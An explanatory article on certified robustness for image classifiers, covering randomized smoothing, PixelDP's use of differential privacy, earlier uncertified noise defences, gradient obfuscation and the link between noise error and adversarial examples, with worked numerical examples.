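# Certified robustness from additive noise: the guarantees that preceded randomized smoothing, and their limits

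## What is a robustness certificate, and how can random noise provide one?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "panda" or "stop sign". The most accurate image classifiers are deep neural networks, and since 2013 researchers have known that a tiny, deliberately chosen change to a picture can make such a network return the wrong label. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof, for a particular picture, that no change up to a stated size will alter the label. In 2018 two research groups showed how to use random noise to get such proofs for very large networks. Their methods add noise to the picture many times, run the network on each noisy copy, and return the label that wins on average.

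Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, define an adversarial example as an input that is within a small distance of a normal input but receives a different label. In their example, a network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after someone adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice. The change can also be visible but look harmless, like a few stickers on a stop sign. An attacker may be able to observe only the network's outputs (a black-box attack) or may also know its weights and gradients (a white-box attack). A defence that aims at the worst case has to withstand white-box attacks.

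Let x be the original picture, represented as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and let v be the adversarial perturbation, the list of changes that the attacker adds to x. Whether v counts as small depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(v₁² + v₂² + …), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change. To give a sense of scale, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 levels, the whole range of an ordinary image file, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. The table lists their four examples, with the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms calculated from them.

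| Pixels changed | Change to each, in levels out of 255 | ℓ2 norm | ℓ1 norm | ℓ∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 80 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 25 | 1.0 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1.0 | 32 | 0.03 |

So four perturbations of equal ℓ2 length can differ by a factor of about 30 on either of the other measures, and a guarantee has to specify which measure it uses. An ℓ2 length of 1.0 is also small. A sticker that shifts 1,000 pixels by 100 levels each has an ℓ2 length of about 12.

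### Surviving attacks and having a proof

Most early defences had no proof of robustness. Their designers published them after the networks withstood the attacks known at the time. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, report that defensive distillation, a training method, worked until Carlini and Wagner designed an attack that defeated it. They also describe a group who argued that adversarial examples would not matter in the physical world, because a moving camera rotates and rescales the picture. Athalye and Sutskever then built examples that survived rotation and rescaling. By Wong and Kolter's account, attackers broke many of the defences in papers at one machine learning conference before peer review had finished.

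A failed attack shows only that one particular search did not find a harmful v. As Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) explain in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, running an attack gives a lower bound on the damage that the worst perturbation can do, but a defender needs an upper bound. They computed an upper bound for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network misclassifies 4.2% of clean test digits, and their certificate shows that no attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1 can raise the error above 35%. The true worst-case error lies somewhere between the error that the best known attack achieves and 35%.

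Certificates of this kind are conservative. The method either proves that no perturbation within the stated size changes the label, or it gives no certificate. The lack of a certificate does not imply that a perturbation that changes the label exists. A certificate also proves only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct, so a classifier can be certified to give the same wrong label to a picture and every picture near it.

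### The smoothed classifier

The noise-based defence begins with an ordinary network f, the base classifier. Around it the defender builds a smoothed classifier g. To label x, one draws random noise z, with an independent Gaussian value for every pixel, runs f on x + z, and repeats this with fresh noise. In the version that Cohen and colleagues analyse, g(x) is the class that f returns most often:

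g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + z) = c) is largest, where z ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel, and the defender picks it in advance. On a noisy copy of x, f returns the most likely class with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. If f labels 90% of the noisy copies "panda" and 6% "gibbon", then pA is 0.90 and pB is 0.06. The certified radius R is the size of perturbation up to which the proof holds, and it grows with the gap between pA and pB.

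Nobody can compute pA and pB exactly for a deep network, so researchers estimate them by sampling and allow for the sampling error. This leaves a small probability τ that a computed certificate is false. In their main experiments, Cohen and colleagues estimated pA from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and set τ to 0.1%.

Results on a whole test set are usually summarized by certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test pictures that g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues trained several classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. One of them, with σ = 0.50, labels 57% of unaltered test pictures correctly. Its certified accuracy is 37% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 and 19% at 2.0. Up to sampling error, these figures are lower bounds on the accuracy of g against any attack of that size, including attacks not yet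 invented.

The guarantee applies to g, not to the network f inside it, which may be as easy to fool as any other. Someone who certifies a picture using g and then, to save time, runs f without noise on the next perturbed picture has no guarantee for that prediction. The network f can also mislabel the clean picture x while g labels it correctly, because g depends on how f behaves across all the noisy copies of x, and x itself has zero probability among them.

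### Why overlapping noise gives a proof

All the proofs share one argument, which can be drawn for an image with only two pixels. Each possible image is a point on a plane, coloured blue or red according to the class that f assigns to it. The border between the colours can be very irregular, with thin strips of red reaching deep into the blue. Concentric rings around x, dense in the middle and fading outwards, show where the noisy copies of x land. If 90% of the copies land on blue, g returns "blue". Suppose an attacker now moves the image a short way to the right, to x + v. The rings move with it, but the colours stay where they are. The question is how much of the shifted noise can land on red.

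Before any network processes them, the two clouds have the same shape and differ only in position, so they mostly overlap if v is short compared with σ. For Gaussian noise, the overlap depends only on the ratio of the ℓ2 length of v to σ, not on the number of pixels. The two clouds are identical in every direction at right angles to v, so only the noise along v matters, and that noise has standard deviation σ however large the picture is.

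No later computation can make the two clouds easier to tell apart. Because the clouds overlap, even the best guesser will sometimes be wrong about whether a noisy picture came from the cloud around x or the cloud around x + v. Running the picture through a network first does not help, since its output contains no information about the picture's origin that the picture itself lacked. If f answered "blue" far more often around x than around x + v, the guesser could use its answers to do better than the overlap allows. That is impossible, so the overlap limits how much the class probabilities can differ between x and x + v, whatever f is.

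The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one region. For two Gaussian clouds with standard deviation σ and centers ‖v‖₂ apart, it equals 2Φ(‖v‖₂/2σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If σ = 0.5 and the perturbation has ℓ2 length 0.5, the cloud shifts by one standard deviation and the total variation distance is 0.383. The probability of the blue part of the sheet can therefore fall by at most 0.383, from 0.90 to 0.517, which is still a majority, so g still outputs "blue". This calculation doesn't require looking inside f or searching for the worst v.

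With more than two classes, the top class's probability may fall by up to 0.383 while the runner-up's rises by up to the same amount, so this bound guarantees the label if pA − pB exceeds twice the total variation distance. In the two-class example, the argument certifies a radius of 0.52. If f had labeled only 60% of the noisy copies blue, the radius would have been 0.13.

Total variation is a crude measure of overlap, and a better measure gives a larger radius for the same network and noise. None of the three papers that built the method relies on total variation for its ℓ2 certificate. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, use differential privacy, a bound originally meant to keep database records secret. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, use Rényi divergence,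 a family of measures of how different two distributions are. For both measures, a theorem guarantees that further processing of the noisy input cannot increase the difference. Cohen and colleagues work out directly which colouring of the sheet would be worst for the defender. This gives the largest radius that pA and pB alone can justify, which is 0.64 in the example above, compared with 0.52 from total variation.

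More noise makes the clouds overlap more, which would by itself increase robustness, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.00. If the base classifier cannot recognise noisy pictures, the gap between pA and pB is small and little robustness can be certified.

### Rival certificates in 2018, and the order of events

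The noise argument requires only that one can run f, whereas other certificates in 2018 relied on the network's internal structure. Wong and Kolter handled networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Where a perturbation could push a unit's input to either side of zero, they replaced the unit's response with a slightly larger convex region. This enclosed every output an attacker could reach in a set simple enough to search. On MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale digits, they proved an error below 5.8% for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, compared with 35% for Raghunathan and colleagues, whose first method covered only networks with a single hidden layer. By November 2018 the same three researchers had a method for ReLU networks in general, described in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness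 to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). But each such proof depended on the activation function and the architecture, and either the amount of computation or the looseness of the enclosure tended to grow with the network. According to Lecuyer and colleagues, every certified defence published before theirs had been tried only on small models and datasets, and one rival team conceded that parts of its method would be "completely infeasible" on ImageNet. The noise-based method produced the first certificates on ImageNet, for Google's Inception-v3 network. On smaller problems, however, Li and colleagues judged its early differential privacy bound too loose to compare with the best rival methods.

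Lecuyer and colleagues released their preprint in February 2018 and called the defence PixelDP, for pixel-level differential privacy. Li and colleagues followed in September 2018 with a paper first titled "Second-Order Adversarial Attack and Certifiable Robustness"; the final version has the title above. Cohen and colleagues posted theirs in February 2019. They introduced the name "randomized smoothing" and explained in a footnote that they had dropped the old name because their improved analysis no longer involved differential privacy.

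"Before randomized smoothing" therefore means before the name and the tight proof, since the defence itself already existed. Li and colleagues add Gaussian noise to every pixel and count the base classifier's votes, which is the procedure that Cohen and colleagues analyse. PixelDP differs somewhat more, since it averages the network's scores instead of counting votes and allows noise after the first layer as well as in the image. Cohen and colleagues nonetheless credit PixelDP with proposing randomized smoothing as a provable defence, and describe the work of Li and colleagues as a stronger guarantee for the same defence. In their final version, Li and colleagues accept that the 2019 bound is tighter than theirs in the ℓ2 norm, and introduce it with the words "Following this work".

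## Why was adding noise without a proof not enough?

Before Lecuyer and colleagues, several groups published noise-based defences in 2017 and supported them with attack results instead of certificates. Some added noise to the training images, others to the image at prediction time or inside the network. Later tests showed that such results can overstate how well a defence works, and theoretical work explains why a network can classify noisy images well and still have adversarial examples close to the originals.

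### Noise defences before PixelDP

Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, used noise only in training. They made ten noisy copies of each training picture and gave them the same label, with σ = 0.3 on MNIST and σ = 0.05 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They also capped the output of each ReLU at 1 to stop small disturbances from growing from layer to layer. They argued that training on adversarial examples protects a network in only a few directions around each picture, while Gaussian noise covers many. In one white-box test, a simple gradient attack needed perturbations about twice as large to change the label, and they concluded that successful attacks would become visible.

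They report results for a much stronger attack, Carlini and Wagner's optimization method, only in black-box form. They built the adversarial examples against a different, undefended network and then tried them on the defended one. Even then, the noise-trained network was no more accurate on CIFAR-10, scoring 76.6% against 77.8% for the undefended network.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, rebuilt the defence from its description and ran their unmodified attack on it, which succeeded every time. The mean ℓ2 length of the perturbation rose by about a quarter on MNIST, from 2.04 to 2.58, and by about a fifth on CIFAR-10, from 0.56 to 0.67. They judged these increases too small to make the attack any more visible. The noise did help a little, but capping the ReLUs added nothing, since noise training alone gave 2.66 and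 0.66.

Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, moved the noise to prediction time. They made adversarial versions of a handwritten 0 that a network classified as other digits, then drew 10,000 random points from a small cube around each one. For most of these versions, the network labelled the majority of the points 0. The adversarial images evidently lay just across the decision boundary, surrounded mostly by points the network classified correctly. Cao and Gong's defence therefore classifies 1,000 random points from a cube around the input and returns the majority label. This is the smoothed classifier g with uniform instead of Gaussian noise, but it came without a proof of robustness.

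They chose the largest cube that did not reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures, which allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, aimed at a particular wrong label, succeeded 100% of the time against the undefended networks, but against the vote it succeeded 0.2% of the time on MNIST and 2.6% on CIFAR-10.

These figures overstate the defence's strength. A majority vote has no usable gradient, so Cao and Gong built every attack against the undefended network and then tried the result on the vote. Such an attack stops as soon as the picture crosses the border, where a vote over the neighbourhood is most likely to restore the right label. When they set the attack to push further past the border, it succeeded every time, with about 70% more distortion on MNIST and 100% more on CIFAR-10. They point out that some of the resulting digits no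 longer looked like the original to a person, so the real success rate was lower. But an attacker who accepts any wrong label can use smaller changes. In that case, the best combination of their ℓ2 attacks succeeded on every picture, and the mean length of the change was 1.58 instead of 1.35 on MNIST and 0.19 instead of 0.11 on CIFAR-10. None of these attacks took the vote into account while searching, so a better one might have needed even smaller changes.

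*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) adds Gaussian noise before every convolution layer (a layer that scans its input for local patterns), in both training and prediction. At prediction time, the classifier sums the class scores from several noisy passes. On CIFAR-10, the noise had σ = 0.2 on the picture and 0.1 before the later layers. At one setting of the Carlini–Wagner attack, this network was 86% accurate, compared with 9% for the undefended network and 48% for the method of Zantedeschi and colleagues. At the strongest setting in that comparison, its accuracy fell to 35%. Training with noise was essential, since adding noise only at prediction time gave an accuracy of about 20% on unaltered pictures. Cao and Gong did not need noisy training, presumably because their cubes were small enough for an ordinary network to tolerate.

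Liu and colleagues adapted the attack to the randomness, so their test was harder than Cao and Gong's. They also showed that, for small σ, averaging the training loss over the noise is roughly the same as adding a penalty on how sharply the loss curves. They linked this penalty to the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the input. The derivation drops higher-order terms and assumes that the loss is convex, which is not generally true of a deep network. It also concerns the training objective as a whole and gives no radius within which the label of a particular test picture is safe.

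### How randomness hides gradients

Liu and colleagues added noise partly "to perturb the gradient to fool gradient-based attacks". A white-box attacker usually computes the gradient of the loss, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would increase the network's error. The attacker moves the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error most, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. If the classifier draws fresh noise on every pass, each gradient reflects only one draw. A step that increases the error under that draw may do nothing under the next, so the search wanders and can fail.

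But the adversarial example may still exist. Whether some small perturbation v lowers the average score of the right class below that of another class depends on the network and the noise distribution, not on how well an attacker can estimate a gradient. Randomness of this kind makes the search harder, but an attacker can compensate by using more computation.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used a remedy called expectation over transformation. For additive noise it rests on the identity

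∇ₓ E[f(x + z)] = E[∇ₓ f(x + z)],

where f now stands for the network's class scores rather than its label. The gradient of the average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can compute gradients for k independent draws of the noise and step in the direction of their mean. The random part of the estimate shrinks with the square root of k, so 100 draws reduce it tenfold. This is a fairer test, because a classifier that averages over noise bases its answer on the averaged scores, and the attack now works on those same scores. The attacker needs to know only the distribution of the noise, not the values that the defender will draw.

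Stochastic activation pruning is a defence that randomly switches off units inside the network. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradients over ten random draws per step and fixed a numerical instability in them, which reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with changes of at most 0.031 per pixel. A second defence randomly resized each ImageNet picture and padded it with zeros. Its designers' best attack had left an accuracy of 32.8%, and they had dismissed an attack over many more random choices as "computationally impossible". Averaging gradients reduced the accuracy to 0.0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

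Athalye and colleagues examined these two among nine uncertified defences from one 2018 conference. Seven relied on hiding gradients in some way, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The study did not cover region-based classification or Random Self-Ensemble, so it does not show how they would have fared.

Better testing does not remove the underlying problem. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of hidden gradients, such as a one-step attack that does better than an iterative one, but cautioned that the list might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers nevertheless began to treat the absence of these signs as sufficient evidence that a defence was sound. The paper argues that the checklist is not a conclusive test, and that hidden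 gradients often account for most of the apparent robustness of noise-injection defences.

### What errors in noise imply about adversarial examples

Even without hidden gradients, a network that handles random noise well can be easy to attack, because pictures have so many pixels. Suppose the border between two classes is a flat plane at a distance D from the picture x. An attacker who moves straight towards the plane needs a perturbation of length D. A random perturbation spreads its length over all d dimensions of the picture, and only about 1/√d of that length points towards the plane. It therefore typically has to be about √d times as long as the adversarial one to reach the plane. For a CIFAR-10 picture, d is 3,072, so the factor is about 55.

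Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this relation for flat borders and extended it to curved ones, provided the curvature is small. They measure curvature by fitting balls against the border from either side. The tighter the bend, the smaller the ball that fits, and the curvature is one divided by the smallest such radius. For noise in a single random direction, their theorem has the demanding condition that this radius be at least 5d times the distance D, which is over 15,000 times for a CIFAR-10 picture. The evidence that real networks behave as if they met this condition is experimental. Fawzi and colleagues report that their estimates closely matched the behaviour of several state-of-the-art networks. Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, later derived the √d factor for Gaussian noise, again for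 flat or nearly flat borders.

The same theory covers an attacker restricted to a random subspace of m dimensions. If the attacker can search freely within that subspace, the factor falls to √(d/m). With 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connected the distance to the nearest error with something easy to measure, the share μ of noisy copies that the network mislabels. For a flat border the derivation is short. Only the part of the noise that points towards the plane matters, and its standard deviation is σ. The network errs when this part exceeds D, so

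μ = P(N(0, σ²) > D) = Φ(−D/σ), and therefore D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ and is negative when μ is below one half. For σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33 and D is about 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture lies σ√d = 5.54 away from the original. So a linear classifier that correctly labels 99% of random copies at a distance of 5.54 has an error at 0.23, more than 20 times closer.

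The formula doesn't give the distance from x to a curved border. For example, a network that is right everywhere within 5.71 of x and wrong everywhere beyond would also mislabel 1% of the noisy copies, but its nearest error would be 5.71 away from x.

A weaker statement holds for every classifier, but it concerns the noisy copies instead of x. It follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how fast a region gains probability as it expands. Suppose the region where the network errs has probability μ and is enlarged to include every point within a distance ε. Among all regions with probability μ, the one beyond a flat plane gains the least, so the enlarged region has a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ). This bound reaches one half when ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). With the numbers above, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the shape of the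 border. The imaginary network is consistent with this, since its typical noisy copy, at 5.54 from x, is only 0.17 from the nearest error.

Real networks resembled the flat case. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, Ford and colleagues found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies of each picture, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that a gradient attack could find. Most pictures lay close to the line the formula predicts. In one example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts an error with that label at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189, although a typical noisy copy was 31 away from the original. An attack that could choose any wrong label found an error at 0.024. An adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception, since it resisted small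 perturbations better but handled noise no better.

Noise training brought Zantedeschi and colleagues little, partly because the nearest error is much closer to the original picture than a typical noisy copy is. Moving that error far away requires an error rate in noise close to zero, which training does not achieve. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.15 until it correctly labelled 99.9% of the noisy training pictures, but it labelled only 77.5% of noisy test pictures correctly. They also recommend measuring accuracy in noise as a check on new defences, since it takes little computation. Several published defences that hid gradients, including random resizing, did no better in Gaussian noise than an undefended network.

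The relation of Ford and colleagues gives an upper bound on the robustness of the unsmoothed network f around noisy copies of x, while a certificate gives a lower bound on the robustness of the smoothed classifier g at x itself. Both bounds can use the same expression, −σΦ⁻¹(μ). With σ = 0.5 and μ = 10%, it equals 0.64, which is the radius that Cohen and colleagues certify for g in the earlier two-class example. For f, it means that at least half of the noisy copies have an error within a distance of 0.64.

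In 2017, Cao and Gong counted votes over noisy copies of an input, but they did not derive a guaranteed lower bound from the votes. Liu and colleagues later remarked that PixelDP uses a very similar idea to theirs, from the perspective of differential privacy, and that their own paper had appeared first. According to Lecuyer and colleagues, the earlier designs did not explain where to add the noise, how much to add, or what robustness it guarantees.

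## How did PixelDP turn differential privacy into a certificate?

Differential privacy began as a method for publishing statistics about a group of people without revealing any one person's data. Suppose a hospital publishes the exact number of its patients who have diabetes, and publishes it again after one patient has left. Anyone who compares the two numbers learns whether that patient has diabetes. Adding random noise to each number before publishing it hides the difference, and differential privacy gives a precise measure of how well. Lecuyer and colleagues, whose final paper appeared at a 2019 security conference, noticed that the same definition works with pixels in place of patients, where it limits how far an attacker can shift a classifier's output by altering a picture.

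### The picture as a database

Let A be a randomized procedure that takes a database d and returns some output. It satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of databases d and d′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(A(d′) ∈ S) + δ.

The inequality also holds with d and d′ exchanged, since it covers every pair. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small extra difference. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, an outcome with a probability of 10% under one database can have at most 32% under the other. If ε = 0, δ limits the total variation distance between the two output distributions. The measure of overlap from the earlier argument about two clouds of noise is therefore a special case of differential privacy.

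In PixelDP, the picture x is the database, its pixels are the records, and A is a classifier with random noise inside it. *On the Connection between Differential Privacy and Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018), the first version of the paper, began with the standard notion of neighbouring databases, in which two pictures are neighbours if they differ in a single pixel, by any amount. It then replaced the count of changed pixels with a norm, so that two pictures are neighbours if their difference v has size at most L. The network's designer picks L, the "construction attack bound", and chooses the amount of noise to match.

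PixelDP uses differential privacy even though the pixels are not secret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which retells the proof, describes this use of privacy as "conceptual rather than sociological". Most of the privacy literature, according to Dwork and Roth's *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014), considers one static database that is subject to many analyses. Each noisy answer reveals a little more, because averaging a thousand noisy counts nearly removes the noise. PixelDP can deliberately average hundreds of noisy runs on the same picture because the certificate concerns the average score itself, and the estimate of that average doesn't need to be private.

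PixelDP also doesn't protect the privacy of the people whose pictures trained the network, as Phan, Thai and colleagues (2019) point out in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*. Protecting them requires applying differential privacy to training, with the training set as the database and the training algorithm as the randomized procedure. A network can have either guarantee without the other, and Phan and colleagues designed a training method to provide both.

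### From private scores to a stable label

A classifier usually produces a score between 0 and 1 for each class and returns the class with the highest score. PixelDP adds noise inside the network, which makes the score for class k a random variable, A_k(x). It returns the class with the highest expected score E[A_k(x)], the average over the noise.

The definition of differential privacy limits the probabilities of events, so the first step is to turn it into a limit on averages. For every perturbation v of size at most L,

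E[A_k(x)] ≤ e^ε E[A_k(x + v)] + δ.

The proof takes a few lines. The expected value of a quantity between 0 and 1 equals the area under the curve that shows, for each threshold t, the probability that the quantity exceeds t:

E[A_k(x)] = ∫₀¹ P(A_k(x) > t) dt.

For any fixed t, "the score exceeds t" is an event, so the definition applies to it:

P(A_k(x) > t) ≤ e^ε P(A_k(x + v) > t) + δ.

Integrating both sides over t from 0 to 1 turns the two probabilities back into expected values and leaves δ unchanged, because the interval has length 1.

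The proof depends on the range of the scores. If they ran from 0 to 10, the last term would be 10δ. An earlier version of the paper mistakenly claimed that the bound also held for outputs that can be negative. Lecuyer and colleagues later corrected this by bounding the positive and negative parts separately. The error affected only the extension to regression, where a network predicts a number instead of a class.

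The second step compares two classes. Let k be the class with the highest expected score on the original picture and i any other class. Since x and x + v are interchangeable in the bound, it limits both how far the score of k can fall and how far the score of i can rise:

E[A_k(x + v)] ≥ (E[A_k(x)] − δ) / e^ε,

E[A_i(x + v)] ≤ e^ε E[A_i(x)] + δ.

The label cannot change if the lowest possible score of k is still above the highest possible score of i. Multiplying through by e^ε and collecting terms gives the PixelDP robustness condition, with the maximum taken over all classes other than k:

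E[A_k(x)] > e^(2ε) max E[A_i(x)] + (1 + e^ε) δ.

The factor e^ε appears twice because the attacker can lower one score and raise the other at the same time. When ε = 0, the condition is that the gap between the two scores must exceed 2δ, which is the total variation rule again.

The condition depends only on the expected scores on the unaltered image and a valid pair (ε, δ). In practice, the defender estimates the scores by sampling and uses a lower confidence limit for the top class and upper confidence limits for the others.

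### Why δ is not a chance of failure

In privacy, people often describe δ as a probability of failure, and a value like 0.05 is alarming. A procedure that publishes each of a hospital's patient records in full with a probability of 5% satisfies the definition of differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0.05, yet it completely exposes about one patient in twenty. By analogy, one might expect a PixelDP certificate with δ = 0.05 to be false for one picture in twenty.

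Lecuyer and colleagues stress that PixelDP's condition holds with certainty for exact expected scores, even when δ is above zero. This is because PixelDP bases its answer on an average, and the bound on that average already includes δ. If an attacker could move a score from 0 to 1 on 5% of the noisy runs, for example, the expected score would rise by 0.05, which δ already allows for. A larger δ makes the condition harder to meet without making a certificate less reliable.

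The remaining uncertainty comes from estimating the scores. It is unrelated to δ, and the defender can make it as small as desired by running the network more times.

### How much noise the guarantee requires

Suppose g is the part of the network before the noise. If the noise goes directly into the picture, g simply returns the picture. The sensitivity of g is the largest change in its output that an attack of size L can cause:

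Δ_{p,q} = max ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖_q over all x, x′ with ‖x − x′‖_p ≤ L.

The two indices are the norms that measure the attack and the change in g's output, respectively. PixelDP uses one of two standard kinds of noise, with a standard deviation proportional to this sensitivity.

Laplace noise has a density proportional to e^(−|u|/λ), where u is the distance from the centre and λ is the scale. Moving the centre by Δ changes |u| by at most Δ, so the density at any point changes by a factor of at most e^(Δ/λ). With many independent values the exponents add up, which is why the relevant sensitivity is Δ_{p,1}, in the ℓ1 norm. Setting λ = Δ_{p,1}/ε therefore gives (ε, 0)-differential privacy. The standard deviation of Laplace noise is √2 times its scale, so the formula in terms of σ is

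σ = √2 Δ_{p,1} / ε.

For Gaussian noise the ratio of the two densities has no upper limit. At a point that lies a distance u beyond the first centre, on the side away from the second, the ratio is exp((2uΔ + Δ²)/2σ²), which keeps growing with u. No finite ε covers every outcome, but outcomes far out in the tail are rare, and δ accounts for them. The standard result is that

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) Δ_{p,2} / ε

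gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy, provided that ε is at most 1. The restriction matters because for large ε the formula prescribes too little noise to satisfy the definition.

For an example, take Gaussian noise in the picture, with L = 0.1 in the ℓ2 norm, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. Then Δ_{2,2} is 0.1 and σ is √(2 ln 25) × 0.1, or about 0.25. This is roughly 65 of the 255 levels of an ordinary image file, so the noisy picture looks very grainy. The robustness condition becomes

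top score > 7.39 × runner-up + 0.186.

A picture with expected scores of 0.9 and 0.05 passes because its top score exceeds the right-hand side, which is 0.56. In the worst case, its top score falls to 0.31 and the runner-up rises to 0.19. A picture with scores of 0.7 and 0.1 fails because it would need a top score of 0.92. The bound allows its top score to fall to 0.24 and the runner-up to rise to 0.32.

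The second picture still has a certificate for smaller attacks. σ is fixed once the network is trained, but many pairs of ε and δ describe the same noise. For each picture, the defender can search for the pair that gives the largest L while meeting the robustness condition. For scores of 0.7 and 0.1, the best pair is ε ≈ 0.85 and δ ≈ 0.046, which gives a certified radius of about 0.084. For scores of 0.9 and 0.05, the radius grows from 0.1 to about 0.12, and the limit ε ≤ 1 prevents a larger value.

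That limit also caps the radius for every picture. Even if the top score is 1 and all the others are 0, the largest L the Gaussian formula allows is about 0.57σ, or 0.145 in this example. For the picture with scores of 0.7 and 0.1, the total variation argument would certify a radius of about 0.196, more than twice what PixelDP certifies. Differential privacy with ε = 0 includes that argument, but the Gaussian formula cannot use it because the formula divides by ε. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) describes the early privacy-based bounds as "sound but slack".

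Since each picture has its own radius, PixelDP uses one attack size to build the network and another to judge its predictions. The first, L, determines the noise in training and prediction. The second, the prediction robustness threshold T, is the radius a prediction must reach to count as robust, and an operator can change it without retraining. A network built for a small L will have few or no certified predictions if T is much larger.

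### Where to put the noise

Under the post-processing property of differential privacy, any computation on the output of an (ε, δ)-private procedure is also (ε, δ)-private. The same principle kept later computation from separating the two clouds of noise. The defender can therefore add noise at any point in the network, as long as the sensitivity of everything before that point can be bounded. Lecuyer and colleagues consider four such points.

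The simplest place to add the noise is the picture itself. The sensitivity is then L, in the ℓ1 norm for Laplace noise or the ℓ2 norm for Gaussian noise. The only change to training is to add the same noise to the training pictures, which is needed for good accuracy but not for the guarantee.

The noise can also go after the first layer, which in an image classifier is usually a convolution. A convolution is linear, so it is equivalent to multiplication by a matrix W. The sensitivity is L times the largest factor by which W can stretch a perturbation. For an ℓ1 attack, this factor is the largest ℓ1 norm of any column of W if the noise is Laplace, and the largest ℓ2 norm of any column if it is Gaussian. For an ℓ2 attack and Gaussian noise, it is the largest singular value of W.

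Training has to account for the sensitivity. If the noise stayed fixed while the weights could grow freely, the network could multiply its first-layer weights by 100 and make the noise irrelevant, which would improve its classification but lose its guarantee. Lecuyer and colleagues use two methods to prevent this.

In one method, the noise grows with the weights. At each training step, the program computes the current sensitivity and multiplies a standard noise sample by it. Because the sensitivity is part of the calculation, the gradient includes the weights' effect on the noise. Training can then balance better predictions against lower sensitivity.

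The other method fixes the noise and holds the sensitivity at 1 per unit of attack size. For ℓ1 attacks, this only requires rescaling the columns of W. For ℓ2 attacks, Lecuyer and colleagues follow every gradient step with a projection that pushes all the singular values of W towards 1. The projection comes from Parseval networks, an earlier work on robust networks. Keeping the largest singular value at or below 1 would be enough, but computing it directly during training is very slow.

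The projection is also approximate. In the first version of the paper, Lecuyer and colleagues report that the actual sensitivity could be "quite a bit larger" than 1, so they reduced L to match. At a sensitivity of 1.25, for instance, the guarantee of a network designed for L = 0.1 would hold only for L = 0.08.

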